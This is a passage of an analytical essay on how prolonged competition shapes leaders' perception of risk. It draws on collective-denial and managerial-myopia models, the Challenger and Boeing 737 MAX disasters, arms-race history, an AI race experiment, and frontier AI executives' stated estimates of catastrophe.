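Most of the managers were vice-presidents or managing directors, not heads of companies. For chief executives, the closest evidence is Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz's *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), which found that the heads of banks generally kept their shares as the crisis approached and lost heavily as a result. Employees lower down also kept theirs. Bénabou notes that the staff of the investment bank Bear Stearns held 30 percent of its shares until its last day. If these people had expected their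 banks to collapse, many of them would presumably have sold. But loyalty can also stop people from selling their own company's shares, so these shareholdings are weaker evidence than a second home.

### How denial spreads through a group

People who work together usually see the same warnings, and Bénabou's paper explains how they can still fail to correct one another. In the model, people work on a joint project and all receive the same news about it. When the news is bad, each person can accept it and stop working, or ignore it and carry on. Nobody has private information, so nobody has a reason to copy the others in the belief that they know more.

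In all of them, each person's result depends partly on what the others do, and people feel hope or dread while they wait for it. If my colleagues ignore bad news and push on with a failing project, they make my losses worse, and I can't stop them. The truth is then more painful than it would be if they were realistic, so I have more reason to ignore it too. When I carry on as well, I make the truth more painful for them.

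Bénabou derives a condition for this to trap a whole group:

(1 − q)(H − L) < (1 − α)(−L).

H is the value of carrying on if the news is good, and L is its value if the news is bad, which here is negative. The chance of good news is q. A share α of each person's result depends on their own work, and the remaining 1 − α depends on everyone else. The left side is the hope people lose because someone who habitually ignores bad news can't entirely trust a memory of good news. The right side is the harm that colleagues do to each person by carrying on after bad news. When the condition holds, the same group could settle into either shared realism or shared denial across a range of emotional sensitivity.

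Suppose that H is 10, L is −10, the chance of good news is 90 percent and a fifth of each manager's result depends on their own work. The left side is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the right side is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the condition holds. Suppose also that doing the work counts as −1 for each manager, that hope or dread counts for a quarter of the result a manager expects, and that bad news then arrives.

A manager who ignores the news loses 3, of which 1 is the wasted work and 2 is the damage that work does to their own result. If the colleagues have accepted the news, ignoring it also brings hope worth 2.5, which is less than the 3 lost, so the manager does better to accept it. If the colleagues are ignoring the news, the manager will lose 8 because of them either way. Accepting the news then brings dread worth −2, while ignoring it brings hope worth 2. This difference of 4 is more than the 3 lost, so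 the manager does better to ignore the news.

| | Manager accepts the news | Manager ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues accept it | 0 | −3 + 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Colleagues ignore it | −8 − 2 = −10 | −11 + 2 = −9 |

Each manager therefore does whatever the others do, and if the group ignores the news, everyone ends up 9 worse off than if the group had been realistic. If only a tenth of each manager's result depended on colleagues, the right side of the condition would fall to 1, and only one of these two outcomes would be possible.

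Denial does not spread when other people's optimism helps. If a sports team keeps trying after a bad start, its effort improves its chances, so each player finds it easier to admit how bad things are. Bénabou expects collective denial mainly in ventures with a large possible gain and a rare but disastrous loss, and among people who can't easily leave. The model also predicts that beliefs will spread downward, because employees have more reason to share a chief executive's denial than the reverse. A chief executive's mistakes can put employees out of work, while one employee's mistakes rarely hurt the chief executive much.

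Bénabou's theory describes how denial could spread, but it is not evidence that denial spread on Wall Street. From the outside, a group in denial looks much like a group that has made an honest mistake together. Bénabou predicts that denial spreads only when other people's mistakes are harmful. This could help distinguish the two, because a shared forecasting error should not depend on whether those mistakes are harmful.

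The same reasoning might apply to rival companies whose products endanger one another. In Tan's race to AGI, where the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision, a player who underestimates the disaster makes the same choice as one who judges it correctly, but worries less. A manager in Bénabou's model had to give up 3 to stay hopeful, but here the false belief does the player no harm unless the rival might also wait. In that case, the player may launch and lose a chance to avoid the disaster.

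## What years of pressure do to time horizons and warning signs

Most experiments on competition last about an hour, but an executive may face the same rivals for a decade. In that time, they may start to give the distant future less weight. The company will probably also survive some faults that could have ended in disaster, and its managers may come to see those faults as less dangerous. Economists have looked for shorter time horizons in how companies invest, while psychologists and sociologists have studied close calls and past accidents.

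### Borrowing from next year

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that a manager who wants a high share price can have a reason to sacrifice the future. Economists used to argue otherwise, because they thought investors would notice and mark the shares down. In Stein's model, investors see a company's earnings but can't tell how much comes from lasting profitability and how much from luck. The manager can also secretly raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year, for example by spending less time on clients.

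Managers care about today's share price if they might soon have to sell, as in a takeover. They keep borrowing from the future until

next year's earnings lost for the last dollar gained today = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r).

Here r is the return that investors require, π is the chance that the manager has to sell, and α is the weight that investors give to the latest earnings when they forecast later ones. If r is 10 percent and π is zero, the manager will give up no more than $1.10 next year for a dollar today, which costs the company nothing in present value. If π is 10 percent and α is 0.2, the manager will give up as much as $1.47. If π doubles to 20 percent, the limit rises to about $1.93.

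Investors understand this and subtract the inflation they expect from reported earnings. But they would subtract the same amount if a manager stopped inflating earnings, and the company would then look less profitable than it is. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, since everyone would be better off if managers didn't inflate earnings and investors didn't expect them to.

Only part of the effect comes from a shorter time horizon. With π at 10 percent, the manager would give up $1.22 simply because they may not own the shares next year. Deferred pay is meant to counter this part. The rise from $1.22 to $1.47 comes from the reward for looking profitable now. Nothing in the model makes the manager misjudge the future.

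Managers in Stein's model make sacrifices that outsiders can't easily see, so they are more likely to cut spending that looks like an ordinary running cost than to cancel a new factory. Extra safety testing would often look like a running cost. Stein also expects less pressure on start-ups, because their current earnings are a poor guide to their eventual success. But start-up investors may watch other measures, such as user numbers or product launches, which could give managers a reason to inflate those instead.

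### What finance chiefs would give up

*The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) asked finance executives what they would do to reach an earnings target. Eighty percent of respondents said their company might cut spending on areas such as research, advertising or maintenance. Fifty-five percent would delay a new project, even if the delay slightly reduced the company's value.

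The survey also described a project that would return 16 percent, at a company whose capital cost 12 percent. In every version of the scenario, taking the project would reduce this quarter's earnings by ten cents a share. The versions differed only in how the company's earnings compared with analysts' average forecast of $1.90 a share.

| Earnings per share without the project | With the project | Average stated chance of taking it |
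|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project was equally good in every row, but executives were much less likely to take it if it would make them miss the forecast. Companies in a weaker position were also more willing to delay projects. Among unprofitable companies, 71 percent would do so, compared with 51 percent of profitable ones. Among technology companies, 72 percent would, compared with 53 percent of others, though the sample included few technology companies.

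These are answers to hypothetical questions, and only about a tenth of the executives approached took part. Still, people rarely exaggerate how much value they destroy, and Graham and colleagues suspect that the true figures are higher. Eighteen of the 20 finance chiefs they interviewed acknowledged a trade-off between short-term earnings and the best long-run decisions. In Duke Fuqua's *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, Rajgopal explained that finance chiefs dislike the system but feel they must go along with it or risk losing their jobs. Because they see the damage and accept it, this is evidence about executives' rewards and time horizons, not about whether pressure makes them perceive less danger.

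If stock market pressure causes the damage, companies without listed shares should invest more. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed American companies with similar private ones. The data covered around 300,000 company-years between 2001 and 2011, according to Asker and Ljungqvist's *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*. Listed companies invested substantially less and responded less when opportunities improved. The difference was greatest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, which is where Stein's model predicts the most pressure.

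But companies choose whether to list, and those that do may differ in ways the matching missed. The 46 private companies in Graham and colleagues' survey were no less willing than listed ones to delay a project to meet an earnings target. Perhaps their lenders or owners also watch earnings closely. Both studies are also about pressure from investors, which overlaps with pressure from rivals but isn't the same.

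### Would athletes die to win?

Between 1982 and 1995, Bob Goldman repeatedly asked elite athletes whether they would take a drug that guaranteed victory but killed them within five years. He reported that about half said yes. The "Goldman dilemma" became a standard illustration of how competition makes people ignore the future.

In *Would they dope?*, Connor, Woolf and Mazanov (2013) found no peer-reviewed account of these surveys and little information about how Goldman had recruited the athletes. They put Goldman's question and two variations of it to 212 athletes at a track and field meeting in Canada.

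| Drug that guarantees an Olympic gold medal | Athletes who would take it |
|---|---|
| Illegal, and kills them in five years | 2 |
| Legal, and kills them in five years | 13 |
| Illegal, with no mention of death | 25 |

The two who accepted the original bargain make up about 1 percent of the sample. *Would you dope?* (Connor and Mazanov, 2009) found a similar rate in an earlier telephone survey, in which 2 of 250 members of the Australian public accepted. Asking in an interview rather than online made no difference, nor did mentioning death before the medal.

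Doping may have become so disreputable that athletes won't admit they would consider it. This could explain why more of them accepted a fatal drug when it was legal, though 94 percent still refused. The athletes were about 21 on average, and only a fifth had competed internationally, so the results might differ among Olympic finalists.

Refusing the bargain doesn't necessarily show a long time horizon either. In later interviews summarised by Adelphi University, athletes didn't believe a pill could replace training, and felt that winning with one would undermine years of work. The bargain also meant certain death, whereas the German fighter pilots who flew more missions after a former comrade was honoured were accepting a higher chance of death. That is easier to put out of mind, and closer to the risk an executive takes by launching a hazardous product.

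### How a close call can be reassuring

A near miss is an event that would have ended badly without luck. In principle it gives managers a warning without the harm, but Dillon and Tinsley suspected that managers count near misses as successes. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports their experiments testing this.

Researchers first asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. People rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who didn't.

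Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk that people feel from the probability they would calculate. Near misses lowered the felt risk, but not necessarily people's estimates of the probability of failure. This is some of the most direct evidence that experience can make a danger look smaller. A researcher who asks only for a probability may therefore miss the change. The executive in the earlier example kept saying 6 percent while growing more confident in the engineers.

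Expertise seems to offer little protection against the false sense of security that follows a near miss. In related research described in Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*, both risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) attributes riskier choices after near misses to people neglecting the underlying odds and giving too much weight to the details of the case in front of them, where nothing went wrong.

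But some close calls do make people more cautious. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* (2023), a paper on farm injuries, cites several studies in which farmers became more cautious after a near miss, and others in which they felt safer and more in control. The reaction probably depends on what people notice. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) report that people relax after a near miss that looks like a disaster that didn't happen, but take more care after one that looks like a disaster that almost happened.

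None of these experiments involved a rival. Competition could make the problem worse, though, because a company that treats a close call as a success rather than a warning can carry on without stopping to investigate.

### Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. Engineers had known for years that the O-rings were getting damaged.

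In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how engineers came to accept damage to the rings that sealed the shuttle's booster joints. The design called for no damage. When engineers found a scorched ring after a flight in 1981, they ran tests and calculations, concluded that the joint would still seal with a good margin, and classified the damage as an acceptable risk. The next damaged ring looked normal because it resembled the last one. When worse damage appeared, they analysed it and widened the limits again. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Literary Hub's *How We Prepare for the Worst Case Scenario or Fail To* describes it as a version of the near-miss fallacy, in which people dismiss an obvious warning because it does no immediate harm.

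This differs from collective denial, where people ignore bad news because it is painful. NASA's engineers and managers examined the damage and discussed it openly in formal reviews before each launch. Vaughan therefore rejects the popular view that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to stay on schedule. In her account, budget and schedule pressure had shaped what everyone regarded as normal long before the final decision.

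The events of the night before the launch fit this less well. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting because the forecast was far colder than for any previous launch. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that they did so to accommodate a major customer. If so, the managers may have based their decision mainly on how a delay would hurt them.

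People at NASA disagreed widely about the danger. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Before *Challenger*'s last flight, the shuttles had flown 24 times without such a loss. If the engineers were right, the chance of that record was 79 percent (0.99²⁴). Someone who at first thought the two figures equally likely should still have given the engineers' figure a 44 percent chance after those flights. The safe flights were therefore weak evidence of safety, and the scorched rings were evidence that the boosters did not work as designed.

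The space shuttle had some competition for satellite launches, but the *Challenger* disaster is better evidence of how people respond to a recurring fault than of how they respond to competition. It shows how people can get used to a danger over several years without anyone deciding to accept more of it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft. But in July 2011 American Airlines, a longtime Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets, and within weeks Boeing's board approved a faster and cheaper response, the 737 MAX. The MAX updated a 1960s design with larger engines mounted further forward.

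The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, two aircraft crashed after false readings from a single sensor on each aircraft made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down. The crashes killed 346 people.

*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by a US House of Representatives committee, examines what Boeing's staff had known about MCAS, software that could move the plane's horizontal tail. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015, an engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail about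 four times as far. The chief project engineer approved that change, but told the committee he hadn't known MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, using a procedure they already knew. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alarms a failed sensor would set off. The crews who died faced several confusing warnings at once. Boeing's view of the danger therefore depended on its confidence that pilots would step in.

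Boeing had cost and schedule reasons not to question that assumption. Airlines wanted pilots of the older 737 to fly the new one without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. In 2013, Boeing staff noted that calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification and training work, and proposed presenting it as an addition to an existing system. A clock in the programme's conference room counted down to the next deadlines.

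The evidence fits several explanations. Some employees knew enough to be worried, and Boeing did not tell the regulator about the 2012 simulator result. Some senior managers seem to have seen little danger because important facts had not reached them. Others may have found the assumption about pilots convincing because so much money depended on it, but the documents can't distinguish this from an honest mistake. They show most clearly that competition gave people reasons not to ask certain questions.

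After the first crash, the regulator, at least, recognized the risk. The Federal Aviation Administration estimated in December 2018 that without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. Officials judged the risk tolerable for a few months and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report knowing the outcome. Investigators would probably find worried emails, tight deadlines and mistaken assumptions in the records of any large aircraft programme. Without a comparison with programmes that faced similar pressure and produced safe aircraft, the case can show how competition might contribute to a disaster, but not how often it does.

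### Strain and caution

Years of pressure also affect the body. *Cortisol shifts financial risk preferences* (2014), by Narayanan Kandasamy and colleagues, suggests that this may make exhausted executives more cautious rather than reckless. Members of the same research group had earlier found that traders' levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose and stayed high when markets became volatile. Kandasamy and colleagues gave 36 volunteers pills that raised their cortisol by a similar amount for eight days. In another period, the same volunteers took a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which pills were which.

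The volunteers then chose between gambles for real money. A short rise in cortisol had little effect, but after eight days they had become clearly more cautious. An hour-long experiment would not have shown this. If executives react the same way, prolonged stress should make them less willing to take risks, contrary to the simple view that pressure steadily reduces caution.

The volunteers knew the odds of each gamble, so the experiment measured their attitude to risk, not how much danger they saw in an uncertain situation. Cortisol is only one part of the stress response, and eight days is much shorter than a career. An executive in a race also fears losing to a rival, so greater caution could lead them to rush a dangerous launch instead of delaying it.

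Mark Borgschulte and colleagues studied longer periods in *CEO Stress, Aging, and Death* (2021). Using software to estimate age from photographs, they found that chief executives whose industries suffered badly in the 2008–2009 recession later looked about a year older than those whose industries did not. Chief executives also lived about two years longer when state laws protected their companies from hostile takeovers. In Stein's model, the threat of takeover gives managers a reason to sacrifice long-term interests, so the same pressure may shorten both their planning horizons and their lives. But the study did not measure decisions, so it does not show that executives who age under pressure become less careful.

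## How rivals see each other in arms races and racing experiments

An executive in a race has to judge the rival as well as the technology. In Tan's race to AGI, waiting makes sense only if the rival might wait too. With the earlier numbers (AGI worth 50, a launch cost of 9 and a 10 percent chance of a disaster that costs each player 1,000), and a payoff of zero if both wait, a player should launch if it thinks the rival is more than 64 percent likely to launch, and otherwise wait. A player may therefore decide to launch because its beliefs about the rival have changed, even if the technology looks as dangerous as before.

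A race probably changes beliefs about the rival more than beliefs about the technology, because it produces more news about the rival. An executive can learn something from each of the rival's product releases, hiring sprees or boasts, while evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened arrives slowly. But much of this news is ambiguous. A company buying computing power to defend its position looks much like one buying it to take the lead. Political scientists have studied this ambiguity mainly in arms races, so most of the evidence is about governments.

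### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a problem that can arise even when no state wants a war. A state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too, and everyone may end up in more danger. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell whether a rival's weapons are for attack or defence.

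AI may make the problem worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measures of its capabilities are imprecise, so rivals are likely to disagree about who is ahead. Some analysts also expect AI to favour attackers, although others think countermeasures would work.

States can fall into this trap without misjudging each other, but misjudgement makes it worse. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argued that leaders fit new information to what they already believe about a rival, and see the rival's actions as more planned and coordinated than they are. Leaders also know that their own weapons are defensive and assume the rival knows it too, so when the rival arms in response, they take it as a sign of aggression.

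Jervis argued that restraint can calm a frightened rival but encourage an aggressive one, so he did not conclude that leaders should always assume the best. The right policy depends on what the rival wants, which leaders find hard to judge.

### Do common biases favour hawks?

Kahneman and Renshon argued in *Hawkish Biases* (2009) that almost all the biases psychologists had recently discovered make hawkish advice more persuasive than it should be. One is the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances. In a classic experiment, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers really thought. They relied heavily on the essay's position, even when they knew the writer hadn't chosen it. Similarly, an executive who sees a rival rush out a product may decide that the rival is reckless, even though the rival is responding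 to the same pressure as the executive.

People also overestimate how obvious their intentions are to others. During the Korean War, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson thought China could not possibly see the United Nations forces advancing toward its border as a threat. China had warned it would intervene, and it did. People think less of a proposal when it comes from the other side. In one experiment, Israeli Jews rated an Israeli peace plan lower when researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. If executives react this way, they may dismiss a rival's sincere offer to slow down.

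Biases can also favour doves. The wishful thinking in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments could make a dangerous rival look harmless. Kahneman and Renshon count loss aversion as hawkish because it makes concessions painful, but it could also keep a country out of a war by making people reluctant to give up what they have. They concede that leaders can be too optimistic about a peaceful settlement, and that more European politicians in the 1930s should have blamed Hitler's actions on his character.

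A list of biases can't show which side benefits more, because nobody has measured how strongly each one affects leaders. The experiments behind the list did not involve conflict, and Kahneman and Renshon say they have found no deep reason for the pattern. Their argument is most useful as a guide to what to look for in the records of a particular race.

### Overconfidence in a wargame

In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues tested the effect of overconfidence. They recruited 200 people from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, to lead fictional countries. In each of six rounds, players divided their wealth between the military, infrastructure and cash, and chose whether to negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. Winners could earn a bonus. Before starting, players predicted how they would rank among the 200.

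According to a New Scientist report, *Overconfidence is a disadvantage in war, finds study* (2006), players who made unprovoked attacks had predicted they would place about 60th on average, and those who avoided war about 75th. Accurate predictions would have averaged about 100th, and the players with the highest expectations tended to do worst.

Since players made their predictions first, the attacks can't have caused the confidence. But the researchers did not vary confidence at random. Some people may enjoy competing, which could lead them both to rank themselves highly and to attack. The peaceful players also overrated themselves, so overconfidence alone did not make people attack.

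Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, simulated wars between states and found that overconfident states could do better than those that judged their strength accurately. If the same is true of companies, the rivals still in a race after several years may be unusually confident because the less confident ones have dropped out.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, using a rocket it had designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American intelligence agencies soon warned that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Politicians and journalists began to talk about a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. But the United States was ahead. In September 1961 a National Intelligence Estimate put the Soviet force at only 10 to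 25 launchers.

The mistake was partly honest, because American analysts had a rough idea of how many missiles Soviet factories could make but little evidence of how many they were making. Spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and the first useful satellite pictures came only in August 1960.

Estimates also varied with the interests of the people making them. Air Force intelligence usually gave the highest figures, and the Air Force stood to receive many of the new American missiles and bombers. Analysts in the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, tended to give lower figures. Weapons makers and Kennedy's party also gained from the alarm. So did the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, whose boast that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages made his country look stronger than it was. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, but could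 not explain why without revealing secret spy flights.

Some Air Force analysts may have persuaded themselves of what suited their service. But the Air Force may have attracted people who were already worried about the Soviet Union, and the estimates alone aren't enough to separate these explanations. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises a similar question about claims that the United States is in an AI race with China, many of which come from technology companies. Some people making these claims probably believe them, while others may be exaggerating the threat.

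The American missile programme kept growing after the missile gap proved false. Robert McNamara, defense secretary since 1961, explained why in a 1967 speech. The United States had no evidence that the Soviet Union planned to build a large missile force quickly, but it had prepared for the possibility. McNamara said that with better information it would not have needed such a large arsenal. Similarly, an executive who doesn't believe a rival is ahead may still speed up because they can't rule it out.

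### The atomic bomb after Germany dropped out

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but by 1942 Germany had decided against a full-scale effort to make a bomb. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. The physicist Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, described the discovery in *Alsos* (1947).

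J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that the staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when it became clear that Germany had given up on building a bomb. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled why others had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others thought the project should stop but feared for their careers. None of these reasons depended on a mistaken belief that Germany was still pursuing a bomb.

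Richard Feynman, who later investigated the *Challenger* disaster, had also joined the bomb project because of Germany. In a 1981 BBC interview, he said that after Germany's defeat he never considered whether he should still be working on the bomb. He knew the facts behind his decision had changed, but he did not reconsider it.

The officials in charge had other reasons to continue. They had discussed a Japanese target as early as May 1943, and by the end of the war they had to justify about $2 billion of spending. Rotblat also recalled General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, saying in 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, though Rotblat published this four decades later and the wording may not be exact. Fear of a German bomb had helped recruit scientists, but by 1945 the project no longer depended on it.

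### Strangers in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people respond to a rival's moves. They recruited people online and paired them to play companies racing for technological supremacy. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more points immediately. Against a rival who played safe, for example, an unsafe move earned 2.4 points and a safe one earned 1.

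The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But winners and tied players, unlike losers, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. If all of a player's moves were unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, and it fell in proportion to the share that were unsafe.

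Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. Their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their unsafe moves. The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

| Maximum risk | Players | Average share of unsafe moves |
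|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Players took more risks when the maximum was 10 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the earlier results. South Africans made up 69 percent of that group and 23 percent of the other, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The rules may explain why the maximum mattered so little. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, one unsafe move is enough to win. Even with a 90 percent maximum, that move carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and it raises the player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

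In an analysis they had not planned, Fernández Domingos and Han found that the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just made one. Part of this could reflect differences between pairs, since in a pair that is reckless throughout, one player's unsafe moves tend to follow the other's. In the statistical model they had registered in advance, which allows for such differences, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

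If players do copy each other, a single misjudgement can have lasting effects. Suppose two players each repeat the other's last move. If both start safe, they stay safe, but if one wrongly expects an attack and makes an unsafe move, they will take turns making unsafe moves for the rest of the race.

The evidence that falling behind leads players to make unsafe moves is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just played safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to an unsafe move, but this was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimates instead show that those ahead were more likely to make another.

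Players who were behind also had a reason to take risks that was unrelated to fear of losing. The loser could not suffer a setback, so unsafe moves carried no penalty for a player who expected to lose, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm the losers too.

Every pair raced under the same competitive rules, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without a rival. It also didn't measure beliefs during the race. In a survey afterward, players reported whether they had expected their rival to play safe, but the main results are about the players' moves. Someone who answered an unsafe move with another may have expected the rival to make more unsafe moves, or may just have been retaliating.

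### Is racing in a country's own interest?

Sometimes a rival really is dangerous. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing before arguing against it. The argument for racing is that the first country to control AGI could gain enough power to dominate all the others. If an authoritarian state might get there first and use that power to entrench its rule, a democracy that holds back risks its freedom. Racing might also help safety research, because researchers need advanced systems to study and could use them as assistants.

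Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to work on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that this assumes the United States could pull ahead without provoking a preventive war, and would then choose to use its lead for safety.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change the expected payoffs of a race in two main ways. They argue that a race is more dangerous than its advocates think, because aligning AI with human intentions would not by itself prevent misuse or war. They also think winning is worth less, because a small lead may not be enough to dominate a rival, the rival may steal the technology, and a country that loses control of its AI cannot use it to dominate others.

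| What happens | Payoff to a country, according to advocates of racing | Payoff after both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the advocates' payoffs, racing is better whatever the rival does. With the revised payoffs, racing and restraint are equally good if the rival holds back, but racing is still better if the rival races. The revised payoffs therefore justify restraint only if a country's restraint also makes its rival less likely to race.

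Suppose the rival is 90 percent likely to race if the country races. With the advocates' payoffs, restraint is better only if it lowers that chance below about 27 percent. With the revised payoffs, restraint only has to lower it below 60 percent. But if letting the rival win is worth −10 instead of 0, the threshold falls to about 14 percent. The case for racing is therefore strongest when the rival's victory would be terrible and restraint would do little to stop the rival from racing. These thresholds are illustrations, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes.

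Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think such certainty is unrealistic. In 2025 they argued that the United States and China were not yet in a full race, since their governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between the two countries. A country can also try to stop its rival from racing by negotiating an agreement or threatening sabotage, though threatening sabotage could lead to war.

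The argument is about countries, and restraint may be less effective for companies. If one of five companies slows down, it may persuade one rival to do the same, but the other three can carry on. The first company's chief executive may therefore be right that slowing down alone would not stop the race, even if a promise by all five to slow down would stop it.

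## What the heads of frontier AI companies have said about catastrophe

The heads of frontier AI companies have talked about catastrophe for more than a decade. Over that time, their rivalry has grown from a worry in a few private emails into a contest for trillions of dollars. If competition changes how executives see risk, what they say may have changed too.

If leaders are in denial, their estimates of the danger should fall as rivalry grows. If they believe they are in control, their estimates should be steadier, and their faith in their own ability to handle the danger should grow. If rewards alone explain the race, leaders may keep warning of the danger while they keep racing, as Dziuda suggested. If selection explains it, they should have sounded calm from the start. A shorter time horizon would be hard to detect, because most of these leaders already expect the danger to arrive within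 years.

### From the founding emails to early 2026

In February 2015, before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Musk, also a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in 2016 that Google's AI company DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. In 2017 another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that he too feared that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create an AI dictatorship. Sutskever added that OpenAI should not adopt a structure that would let Musk become a dictator.

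These emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They are evidence against the idea that AI companies attracted founders who saw little danger. Altman and Musk seem to have feared what would happen if someone else built the technology, a motive closer to Tan's "saviour premium". The contest may have selected people who took the danger seriously but trusted themselves to handle it. But Altman's email was also a pitch to a rich backer, and Musk alleged in the lawsuit that Altman had exploited his fears.

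The leaders voiced similar fears in public as the race sped up. Altman said in January 2023 that the worst case was "lights out for all of us". In March, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and also set up his own AI company, xAI. In May, Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some leaders have also estimated the danger.

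| Date | Leader | Stated chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for human civilization |
| March 2024 | Musk | 10–20% | AI ends humanity |
| July 2025 | Hassabis | Above zero, probably not negligible | AI causes a catastrophe |
| September 2025 | Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |

Amodei's two figures show no sign that his estimates fell, although competition grew much fiercer in the time between them. But the figures refer to different outcomes, and a leader who has publicly said 25 percent would be expected to explain a later estimate of 5 percent.

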